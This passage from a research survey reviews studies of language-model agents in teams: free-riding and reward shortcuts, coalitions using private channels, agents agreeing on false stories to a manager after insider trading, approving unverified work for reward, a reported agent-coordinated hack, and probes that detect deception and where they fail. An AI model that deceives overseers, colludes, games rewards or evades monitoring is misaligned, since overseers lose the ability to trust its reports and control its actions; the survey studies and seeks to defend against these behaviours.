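- keeping the local reward earns 0.35 + 0.15.

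The two are equal when α = 0.35 + *k*, the threshold given earlier. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore check when its share is above 45%. An agent that received the whole point would do better by checking whenever the query cost is below 0.65.

Malenfant tested nine query costs from 0 to 0.40 and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. The share at which a model began to check more than half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Opus. The table shows how often each model checked.

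| Model | Share 0.05 below the threshold | At the threshold | 0.05 above | All shares below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Opus chose the action with the higher payoff for itself near the threshold, but it often checked when its share was much lower and checking reduced its payoff more. All five models could work out which action gave them the higher payoff, so these differences reflect what they prioritized. Fable's explanations typically acknowledged the loss and gave the partner's safety as the reason for accepting it.

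This generosity did not carry over to games between two copies of Fable. They checked only 27% of the time at a query cost of 0.10, and they never succeeded as a team at any query cost. About half of Fable's outputs also broke the required format, so the failures weren't all due to unwillingness. Sol, by contrast, was more cooperative with a live partner than its behaviour in the scripted test suggested. At query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents gain if both check, but each gains more if only the other checks. Sol still checked about 80% of the time at costs of 0.20 and 0.25.

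### A perfect score without checking

Malenfant next tuned the models' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past games and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions. The score was the average of both agents' rewards, so the tuning optimised a shared reward.

Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one. This isn't in the instructions, but a model can discover it by comparing games. In three tuning runs, Muse learned to avoid the most valuable option and pick the second most valuable.

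Agents can score higher with this shortcut because it also lets them keep their local reward. A pair can average 1 point per agent, compared with 0.55 when both agents check and warn each other.

Malenfant then changed the game but kept the tuned prompts, and the tuning made the model perform much worse. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, Muse's success fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% for the untuned model. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, Muse's success fell to 0%, compared with 100% for the untuned model.

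Team success alone could not reveal the problem in advance. Three tuned prompts for Opus all reached 100% success in the standard game. With one, the agents checked every time and still had 100% success in both altered games. With the other two, they used the shortcut and failed as Muse did.

### Partners that stop contributing

Agents can also stop contributing when contributing carries no penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied an existing method for training a language model to act as both a planner, which breaks a maths problem into steps, and a reasoner, which carries them out. The method rewards both roles for a correct final answer. During training, the reasoner increasingly sent blank replies or repeated what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do nearly all the work. Accuracy on a standard set of problems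 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much. The model therefore learned to finish in fewer turns, which favored laziness because conversations with a lazy reasoner tended to be shorter. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve it, so they also rewarded steps that influenced what came next. They estimated this influence by deleting a step from the record and measuring how much the probability of the following step changed.

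The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward as an open problem, because a nearly silent agent gets the same credit as one that did most of the work.

Still, training on a shared result can produce useful communication. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations of up to nine agents, all copies of itself, without estimating any agent's contribution. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. Average performance on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work. Every agent could also read its teammates' full records, so information was less likely to stay with one agent.

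In tests involving an AI takeover and a cyberattack, the agents almost always refused to take part but, worryingly, became less likely to report the events to humans as the same training went on. In a third test, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't establish the cause.

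### Crediting a check for the difference it makes

A training program can score a message by comparing the results with and without it. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), several speakers see a scene from different angles and describe it to a listener, who answers a question. A speaker's credit depends on how much the listener's probability of answering correctly falls when the program withholds that speaker's message. If the probability is 0.8 with all the messages and 0.5 without one of them, that message contributed 0.3. A message that only repeats another would contribute nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that simple versions of this comparison take too much computation for long texts, because the model has to regenerate everything that follows.

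Malenfant's CREDIT method uses such comparisons to choose prompts. It creates four versions of each game that look identical but differ in which of each agent's two most valuable options is unsafe. No rule based on the visible values can win all four, so the shortcut fails. For each version, the program replays the game with and without the agent's check and calculates

value of checking = score with the check − best score without it.

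The score accounts for the penalty for querying and the lost local reward. An agent earns credit only if it checks in all four versions. The credit is the smallest of the four values, or zero if that value is negative. CREDIT also trains agents to check, warn and use warnings in separate stages before combining these skills.

The credit rule is very strict. If both agents check and warn each other, the average score is 0.55. Without one of the checks, the score is 0.20 if the uninformed partner chooses wrongly and 0.775 if it guesses correctly. The check is worth 0.35 in the first case and −0.225 in the second, so the agent gets no credit for it. Checking earned no credit in the final stage under any of the three Opus prompts, so the credit formula can't explain why Opus kept checking. A more likely explanation is the first stage, which compares the worst results with and without a check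 (0.55 and 0.20 in this example).

With this method, both frontier models Malenfant tried (Muse and Opus) checked, warned their partners and succeeded in every game, including in both altered versions. Smaller models improved less. In the standard game, OLMo-7B succeeded 42.2% of the time with CREDIT and 2.9% with ordinary tuning. It checked 99% of the time with CREDIT, so most of its remaining failures came from bad warnings or from partners that didn't use the warnings they got.

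Opus also checked every time when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, even though none of these checks improved the result. CREDIT therefore suits settings where missing a danger is much worse than checking unnecessarily, or where a pattern that held during training may not last.

### Rewarding useful facts and questions

Chen and colleagues call the method they used in the ratings game CoSIR. It values a message by how far it lowers the team's surprisal,

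Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(the best option | what agent *i* knows),

which falls as the agents become surer of the right answer.

In each training game, two to four copies of a model choose among four options. Each option has five ratings of poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1). In some games, the ratings that everyone can see favour a wrong option, so the agents have to share what only they know. At each turn, the program samples 16 possible messages, scores them all, and picks one at random to continue the game.

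The program assumes that each listener has a 70% chance of receiving a message, and subtracts 0.01 for each rating reported. A rating worth two bits therefore scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39. A true rating can temporarily make the team less sure, for example by revealing the best option's only weakness. Penalising the speaker for this would teach it to withhold such facts, so the program deducts only the usual 0.01.

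For a question, the program calculates how much a truthful answer would reduce Φ, up to two bits, and multiplies this by the chance that the agent with the answer will speak again. An agent loses 0.10 on each turn that it leaves an answerable question unanswered. Agents also earn a reward when their own answers use what they have heard.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven new tasks, including making decisions from scattered clues, combining facts from separate documents, solving maths problems in conversation and sticking to a correct answer under pressure from others. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same games, rewarding only the team's final result.

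| Model | Average score before training | After training on the final result | After CoSIR | Private facts shared on the clue task, before → after CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% | 68.5% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% | 24.5% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% | 9.9% → 15.3% |

Some of CoSIR's gains on individual tasks were smaller than the variation between runs. Still, the comparison is good evidence that rewarding individual messages teaches more than rewarding the result alone, at least in small models.

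The effect on withholding is less clear. When the researchers classified failures in conversations from three of the tasks, they found withholding in 18.5% before training and 18.7% after. Agents ignored their partners' input less often (down from 26.3% to 22.8%), so some of the improvement probably came from better listening. The method also needs training games in which a program can calculate the value of every fact, which is rarely possible in ordinary work.

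### Asking, volunteering and checking

One of the seven tasks came from Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents sort objects into bins, and each knows only some of the rules for where the objects belong. The researchers trained small models to imitate a planning program, so their results are more about the communication channel than the reward. They also tested a verifier, a program that rejects moves that break the rules of the game, contradict what the agent knows or repeat information. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B when it reasoned in writing before each move.

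| What agents could do | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, and share freely | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Share, but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Asking for facts helped more than volunteering them. When agents could share but not ask, 79% of the facts they shared were redundant. To volunteer a useful fact, an agent has to work out what its partner lacks, which a question from the partner would reveal directly. Pairs with mismatched abilities also struggled. When one agent could only share and the other could share only when asked, the pair succeeded just 41% of the time even with the verifier, because the first could not ask for what it needed and the second could not offer it unprompted.

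Success was again a poor guide to whether agents had exchanged information. Llama agents that didn't write out their reasoning and couldn't communicate still succeeded in 84.7% of games, largely by trial and error. In a study with 30 people, a silent agent and one that could ask for and share information had similar success rates (91.1% and 92.2%), but the silent agent made almost twice as many rejected moves, and people found it more confusing.

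A communication channel can also lose information even when the agents are willing to share it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two agents take turns sending either the action they favour or a probability for each action. When they send probabilities, they share one new fact per round. When they send only favoured actions, they never share more than the first speaker's first fact, however long they talk, and in a three-round example this leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. In maze experiments, however, the probabilities stated by language models were often no more useful than favoured actions until corrected for bias.

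### When missing information becomes deception

Failing to gather information or pass it on is not in itself deception. An agent that uses Muse's shortcut never learns about its partner's danger, so it has nothing to hide. An agent that gives up reward to learn about the danger and then posts no warning has withheld information, but may just have made a mistake. Gemma-2-2B, for example, checked at 78% of its opportunities, but a correct warning led its partner to the right choice in only 9%. An agent in this game gains nothing by hiding a danger it has discovered, since posting a warning can only raise its reward, so incompetence is a much more likely explanation than deception.

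Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an experimenter would need evidence of three further things. First, the agent must have seen the danger, which the experimenter can check in a log of its queries. Second, its partner must have formed a false belief, for instance that an empty board meant its best-looking option was safe. A partner that knows the option may have gone unchecked has no reason to believe this. Third, the agent must have kept quiet to bring about its partner's choice. An experimenter could test this by varying whether the partner's mistake benefits the agent, while attaching no penalty to warnings. If the agent kept quiet only when the mistake benefited it, that would suggest intent. Under a shared reward, the mistake would also have to benefit the team, as when Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulated robot dropped bottles to make its partner save the glass.

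## Groups of agents that mislead the rest of their team or their manager

Some members of a team may work together to mislead the rest, or the whole team may give its manager the same false account. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Researchers can study the causes of such behaviour better in simulations, where they can change the reward, the communication channel or the instructions and compare the results.

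### Measuring what a coalition costs its team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether some members of a cooperative team will form a coalition against the others. It bases its tests on distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs), in which each agent controls some of the team's choices and the team's score is the sum of smaller scores that each depend on a few of those choices. The agents discuss their plans and then commit to their choices, and the designers want them to maximise the total score.

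In one test, each agent on a software team chooses a ticket (a small job) to work on, and no two agents should take the same one. The table shows a simplified example, with the points the team earns for each pairing of agent and ticket.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent C | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The team does best if A takes ticket 1, B takes ticket 3 and C takes ticket 2, for a total of 17. If A and B care only about their combined points, B takes ticket 2 instead, which raises those points from 10 to 12. C then has to take ticket 3, and the team's total falls to 13. The team's regret is the best possible total minus the actual total, or 17 − 13 = 4.

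Agents that coordinate badly also produce regret, so regret alone can't show collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compared each team that had a coalition with the same team without one. They also calculated the coalition's advantage, which is how much further the other agents fell short of their best available rewards than the coalition's members did. They also had a language model rate the messages from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5.

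### Collusive talk without collusive action

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. In one condition, nothing else changed, and every agent still had instructions to pursue the team's goal. In the other, they also told the pair that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its reward. The table shows how many of 19 models changed compared with teams that had no private channel.

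| | Private channel only | Private channel and coalition instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The private channel alone had little effect on what agents did. The coalition's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, close to the half expected from random variation. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant increase over 50 repetitions, but the researchers chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

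The private channel raised the messages' average collusion rating by 0.51, but some of this increase may be due to ordinary teamwork. In one private message, an agent claimed a job that suited its skills and suggested that its partner pick a different one to avoid duplication, which would help the whole team. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

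Nakamura and colleagues describe some teams as colluding "on paper" because their members planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit the coalition. They don't report what share of plans went this way, but their results for whole models give a rough limit. Of the 15 models that wrote clearly more collusive messages when given coalition instructions, at most four failed to gain an advantage on average. In a separate test, colluding Kimi K2 agents gained no significant advantage even when they chose first, so they passed up better options that were still available.

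In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also ran coalitions on the ticket task and found no measurable advantage with any model or communication network they tried. Together, the results suggest that a private channel alone rarely leads agents to exploit their team. Instructions to serve the coalition had a larger effect, but they also gave the agents a goal that conflicted with the team's, as happens when one team member has its own reward.

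### Powerful members, persuasion and networks

A coalition's power depended partly on its members' jobs. In a simulated hospital, one agent moved scarce supplies between departments. Coalitions that included this agent and pursued their own reward usually gained an advantage. The team's regret stayed at 0.04–0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for an honest team, so a manager who looked only at the team's results would have missed these coalitions. When the researchers told such coalitions to damage the team even if this also hurt the coalition, regret rose to 0.16–0.30.

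Nakamura and colleagues also told coalitions to persuade the other agents by presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours. Presenting poor choices as helpful improved the coalition's average results in only five of nine combinations of model and network. Claiming authority also did so in five, and offering favours in three. The researchers nevertheless conclude that presenting poor choices as helpful worked most consistently. In the worst cases, claiming authority or offering favours more than doubled the coalition's regret, because its members competed for the same ticket.

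In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents repeated the false claim that one colleague was away all week. More agents believed the claim when more liars repeated it, but this harmed the schedule less than the number of believers might suggest. When each liar instead made a false claim about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the claims but the team's score fell further. False beliefs often stayed rare in networks where any two agents were at most two links apart, because honest agents could easily check claims with one another.

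Two remedies worked against coalitions that had instructions to collude or mislead. In the ticket task, a monitor read the private channel and posted reports of any coalition planning to the public board, which cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In the scheduling task, the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability. The share of agents that believed the false claim fell from 20% to zero, although the liars kept repeating it.

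### An agreed story for the manager

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that deceive someone outside the team. The agents manage a company's share portfolio. Public analysis recommends holding a stock, but an insider tells them about a merger that will soon raise the stock's price. After deciding whether to trade, the agents report their reasons to a manager, who may then ask directly whether they knew about the merger.

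In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others three agents divided it. Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the decision and reported it. The researchers tested seven open-weight models with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, in 14,000 runs with single agents and 14,000 with teams.

| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
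| Traded on the inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, among those with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, almost entirely because they made the illegal trade more often. If they had made that trade only as often as single agents, they would have kept up a deception in 35.4% × 91.4% × 99.8% = 32% of runs.

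Some teams agreed on a false account before answering. In one run, three Gemma 3 agents privately decided to deny knowing about the merger in advance, then told the manager it was a surprise. In another, DeepSeek agents agreed to say they had traded only after the public announcement. Onyame and colleagues give these as examples but don't count how many teams coordinated their answers.

These examples nearly meet Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. The agents knew their account was false and wrote that they wanted to hide the source of their information, but the manager was a scripted character, so nobody formed a false belief.

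### Instructions, pressure and divided work

The instructions strongly affected how often agents kept up a deception. The "ruthless" version encouraged agents to cheat and lie for profit, so those that deceived the manager were roughly following their instructions. The "ethical" version required honesty and banned insider trading. Across all five kinds of pressure, teams kept up a deception in 83% of runs with ruthless instructions and 37% with ethical ones. Single agents did so in 60% and 7% of runs, respectively.

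Under pressure, agents sometimes deceived despite ethical instructions, especially in teams. When the scenario included threats of layoffs, the company's closure and the agents' deletion, single agents with ethical instructions kept up a deception in 9% of runs, while teams with ethical instructions did so in 80%.

Dividing the work may explain part of this difference. Maya's job included passing on private market signals, and Noah's was to turn them into a recommendation, so Elena received the tip together with an argument for using it. How the agents communicated mattered less. With Llama 3.1 8B under the same threat, teams kept up a deception in 85% of runs when messages went from one agent to the next and in 78% when all three shared a discussion, compared with 24% for a single agent. The researchers could separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of splitting the decision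 into stages by having one agent work through all three roles in turn.

The experiment used no numerical reward, and nobody trained the agents on the team's results, so it tests only how they respond to instructions and pressure.

### Learning honesty from a smaller model

Onyame and colleagues reduced the deception with a form of on-policy distillation. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher only evaluates it, so the student gets corrections in the situations that its own habits lead to. Their method, PACT, has three steps:

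1. They trained the smallest model in each family on 10,000 examples of honest behaviour, such as admitting to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading. This model became the teacher, and they didn't train it further.
2. They gave each student a lighter form of training on the same examples. Four of the seven students were larger than their teachers.
3. The students answered about 9,800 new prompts. At each token, training reduced the gap between the two models, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the student's probability for a token, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens.

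Suppose the prompt asks whether the model lied earlier. The student gives "No" a probability of 80% and "Yes" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The gap between the two distributions is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the gap falls to 0.15. The teacher can be worse than the student at most tasks, as long as it is more honest.

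The table shows how often agents kept up a deception at each stage.

| | Before training | After honesty examples | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents, all conditions | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams, all conditions | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under threat of closure, all instructions | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| Teams under threat of closure, ethical instructions | 80% | 12% | 3% |

With ethical instructions, the honesty examples alone produced most of the reduction. Distillation made a larger difference when instructions were more permissive. Adding more examples was much less effective than distillation. For Llama 3.1 8B teams under threat of closure, the rate was 28% after 10,000 honesty examples and 26% after 19,800, but 7% after distillation. In that comparison, though, the teacher was the same size as the student.

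Larger student models improved too, but some still deceived the manager often. The deception rate for Llama 3.1 70B teams fell from 84% to 52% with the honesty examples and to 31% with distillation. After distillation, some agents refused to make the trade, while others made it and then told the manager about the tip. The models' scores on three standard tests of maths, science and general knowledge fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

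### Approving work without checking it

Agents can also mislead a supervisor by vouching for each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game from Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both complete a task, such as checking code for bugs, and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept the work only if it has received the complete log of how the other agent did it. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject everything.

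The feedback rewards breaking this rule. Both agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. About 87% of the work is correct, so accepting it unseen earns an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. The more reliable the agents are at their tasks, the stronger this incentive to approve work without checking it.

The agents respond to this feedback during the game, without any training. With Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent accepted unverified work in the first episode, but both accepted it 97.5% of the time in the last four. Agents typically wrote a private note that relaxed the rule, then accepted their partner's work in the next episode.

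These approvals would mislead a manager who took them as proof of a proper check. They are weaker evidence of deception, because the agent sometimes admitted in its stated reason that the full log hadn't arrived.

### What starts the behaviour and what sustains it

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) separated the possible causes by saving 45 games after both agents had accepted unverified work in the same episode for a second time, then resuming each game with one or more changes. The table shows how often both agents went on to accept unverified work. The last row covers separate pairs that never received a reward.

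| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learned that the reward had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents began accepting unverified work because of the reward, and their memories kept them doing so after it ended. When Cahyono stopped the reward and erased one agent's memory, that agent went back to rejecting everything. Its partner, whose memory was intact, still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

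The message limit was also a cause. When Cahyono removed it and planted faulty work, the agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The instructions are a less likely cause, because they told agents to follow the rule while maximising their reward. Removing the part about reward made almost no difference to GPT-6 Luna after the reward had stopped (59%, compared with 56%).

### Rewarding evidence instead of lucky guesses

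Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule without changing the feedback it saw in the game. Their training reward depends on whether the full log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Full log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always does better by rejecting the work, however likely it is to be correct. Adding the log makes judging the work correctly earn the agent more than rejecting everything.

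A penalty for accepting faulty work would be less reliable. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, rejecting it unseen scores higher on average than accepting it unseen only when λ is above (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). This threshold is about 11 when 87% of the work is correct and 36 when 95% is, so designers would have to raise the penalty as the agents improved.

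The researchers also rewarded each agent for getting its own task right, because training them only on checking made them worse at the tasks. In an early comparison, the model completed 86.7% of its tasks correctly with this extra reward and 80.8% without it.

After 192 training games of six episodes each, they tested the model on ten new sequences of ten episodes:

| | Before training | After training |
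|---|---|---|
| Episodes where both agents accepted unverified work | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted unverified work | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks completed correctly (with and without the narrow channel) | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The trained agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, but they wrote a note relaxing the rule after only 32% of these corrections, down from 78%. They acted on such a note in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for the partner.

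This method needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, and Luo and colleagues tested it in only one environment. It also can't make up for a channel too narrow to carry the logs, because an agent that follows the rule then has to reject its partner's work, even though that work is usually correct. When the researchers let the agents send full logs, the trained model accepted work in 92.3% of the cases where the log arrived, about the same as before training.

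## How deception between teammates can be detected

Luo and colleagues could count every approval that broke their rule, because a program recorded whether the full log had arrived. Most teams have no such record, so an observer who suspects deception has to infer the partner's false belief and the sender's intent from other evidence. How much the observer can infer depends on what they can see.

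### Messages and actions

The simplest check is to compare a team's messages with what its members do next, but a match doesn't show that the messages caused the actions. Suppose that in the scout example, smoke always comes from the victim's room and both agents can see it. If the scout always names the smoky room, its message will match the rescuer's choice every time, even if the rescuer ignores the radio and follows the smoke.

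A message can also strongly affect a teammate's action without any visible connection between the two. Suppose instead that the scout tells the rescuer whether the victim is in the "smoky room" or the "clear room", and that the smoke alone is no guide to where the victim is. The smoke is on the left half the time, so the rescuer goes left half the time after either message. A log of messages and directions would show no connection, although the rescuer relies on the scout completely.

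An experimenter can tell these cases apart by keeping everything else fixed, swapping the message, and watching what the receiver does.

| The rescuer | Link between message and direction in the log | Effect of swapping the message |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the smoke and ignores the radio | Perfect | None |
| Combines the smoke with the message | None | Reverses the direction every time |

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, turned this test into a measure called the causal influence of communication. For a given situation, it is

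influence = Σ *p*(*m*) × *p*(*a* | *m*) × log₂[*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the sender chooses message *m*, *p*(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the receiver takes action *a* after that message, and *p*(*a*) is the receiver's average probability of taking that action across all messages. The sum covers every message and action. The influence is 0 for the rescuer who follows the smoke and 1 bit for the one who needs the message.

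In one study, pairs of agents learned to play games with random payoffs. Their interests partly overlapped, but they did not share a reward. Each agent's message predicted its own next action, which looked like communication. But when every message was replaced with a random one before it arrived, the messages that agents tried to send still predicted their actions about as well (0.198, compared with 0.202, where 0 means no relation). Changing a message had practically no effect on the receiver in 89% to 99.9% of games, depending on the number of actions available. Messages predicted actions because the same network layers produced both. With separate networks, the relation fell to 0.028.

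Blocking the channel is a less reliable test. A network that has always received messages may do badly without them because the empty input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training one team with a channel and another without it, instead of cutting the channel after training.

These tests measure how much a message influences its receiver, regardless of whether the message is true. To find out whether a message misled its receiver, an experimenter could replace it with an accurate one and see whether the receiver chooses better. Adding a fact the sender left out would test for harmful withholding in the same way. If the agents use learned signals, the experimenter also needs to know what each signal normally means, and a decoder like Blumenkamp and Prorok's can help with that. None of these methods shows intent, because a scout with a broken camera would produce the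 same results as a lying one.

### Internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers inside its network. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* used one to separate planned betrayals from accidents. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a pair does best if both cooperate but each player gains by defecting. The game reversed a player's choice 10% of the time, so some defections were accidental.

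The researchers examined 1,261 rounds in which an agent told to deceive promised to cooperate and then defected. The agent chose to defect in 1,236 of these rounds and did so by accident in the other 25. The table shows how well classifiers separated the planned betrayals from the accidents. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random planned betrayal higher than a random accident, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

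| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as earlier moves | 0.76 |
| The text of the message | 0.65 |
| Words in the agent's private reasoning | 0.50 |

The probe may have achieved its perfect score by detecting only which move the agent was about to write, because it read the activations at the point where the agent stated its choice. An agent planning a betrayal was about to write "Defect", while one whose choice the game later reversed was about to write "Cooperate". A log of moves before the random reversals would also distinguish the two cases. The result is based on one model and 25 accidental defections, and the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

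A probe is more useful the earlier it warns of deception. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that signals predicting spontaneous deception appear before an agent takes the decisive step and become easier to detect as the task goes on.

Even a probe with a high AUC can miss many cases when its operator limits false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If errors in different turns were independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn would still give an honest run of 20 turns a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

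That probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts from Gemini. This lets researchers check a model whose activations are unavailable. But the probe can respond only to what the transcript contains, so it provides no direct evidence of what Gemini believed.

Withholding is harder for probes to detect than lying. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) were designed to detect lies, defined as statements that a model believes to be false. This excludes statements that are true but misleading, and an agent that says nothing gives the probes no statement to test. The definition does offer a way to separate lies from ignorance. If a model states a fact once the experimenter removes the pressure to deny it, that is one sign that the model believes it. A model that still gives the wrong answer may not know the right one.

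Most training examples for probes come from models that researchers instructed to deceive or rewarded for deceiving, so the probes may miss deception that arises in other ways. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on instructed collusion carried over only partly to collusion that emerged without instructions.

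### Games with a known liar

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need cases where they know who is deceiving whom. Games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and *Among Us* provide these cases by secretly assigning some players to a hostile side. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of Avalon, notes that researchers can measure accuracy precisely because they know every player's role.

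Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave language-model agents the rules and objectives of the game *Among Us* without telling them to lie. In a post about the work, *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, they report that probes trained on very simple examples also worked well in the game. The examples were factual questions that began by asking the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

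Knowing who the liar is doesn't reveal which statements are lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a werewolf may state facts and an honest villager may be mistaken. The paper covers 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Five other models tried to identify a player's side from a single statement and were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

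Verbal cues can also be unreliable. Werewolves in these games scored higher on a measure of emotional language, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"). A player who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is weighing evidence, so the phrase is a poor indicator of emotion or honesty.

Honest players who keep secrets cause many false alarms. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), eight agents played a version of Werewolf and judged one another's statements. Among the honest players, the Seer can check another player's identity, and the Doctor can protect someone from attack.

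| Role | Average share of listeners who flagged a statement as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Werewolf | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 60.5% |
| Ordinary villager | 49.8% |

The Seer and Doctor often withheld information or hedged. Average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57.2% to 48.5% after it revealed what it knew. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the results cover 324 statements, while the paper's abstract gives a total of 7,320.

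Language models may be harder to catch deceiving than people are, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found in 35 games of Mafia played by models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites research in which models playing *Among Us* mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, so a detector that looks only for false statements would miss much of their deception.

All these games give the deceiver a goal that conflicts with the group's. A detector that works on an agent playing a werewolf may not work on an assistant that deletes entries from a software list to help its user, because the assistant has no hostile aim to detect.

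### Written reasoning

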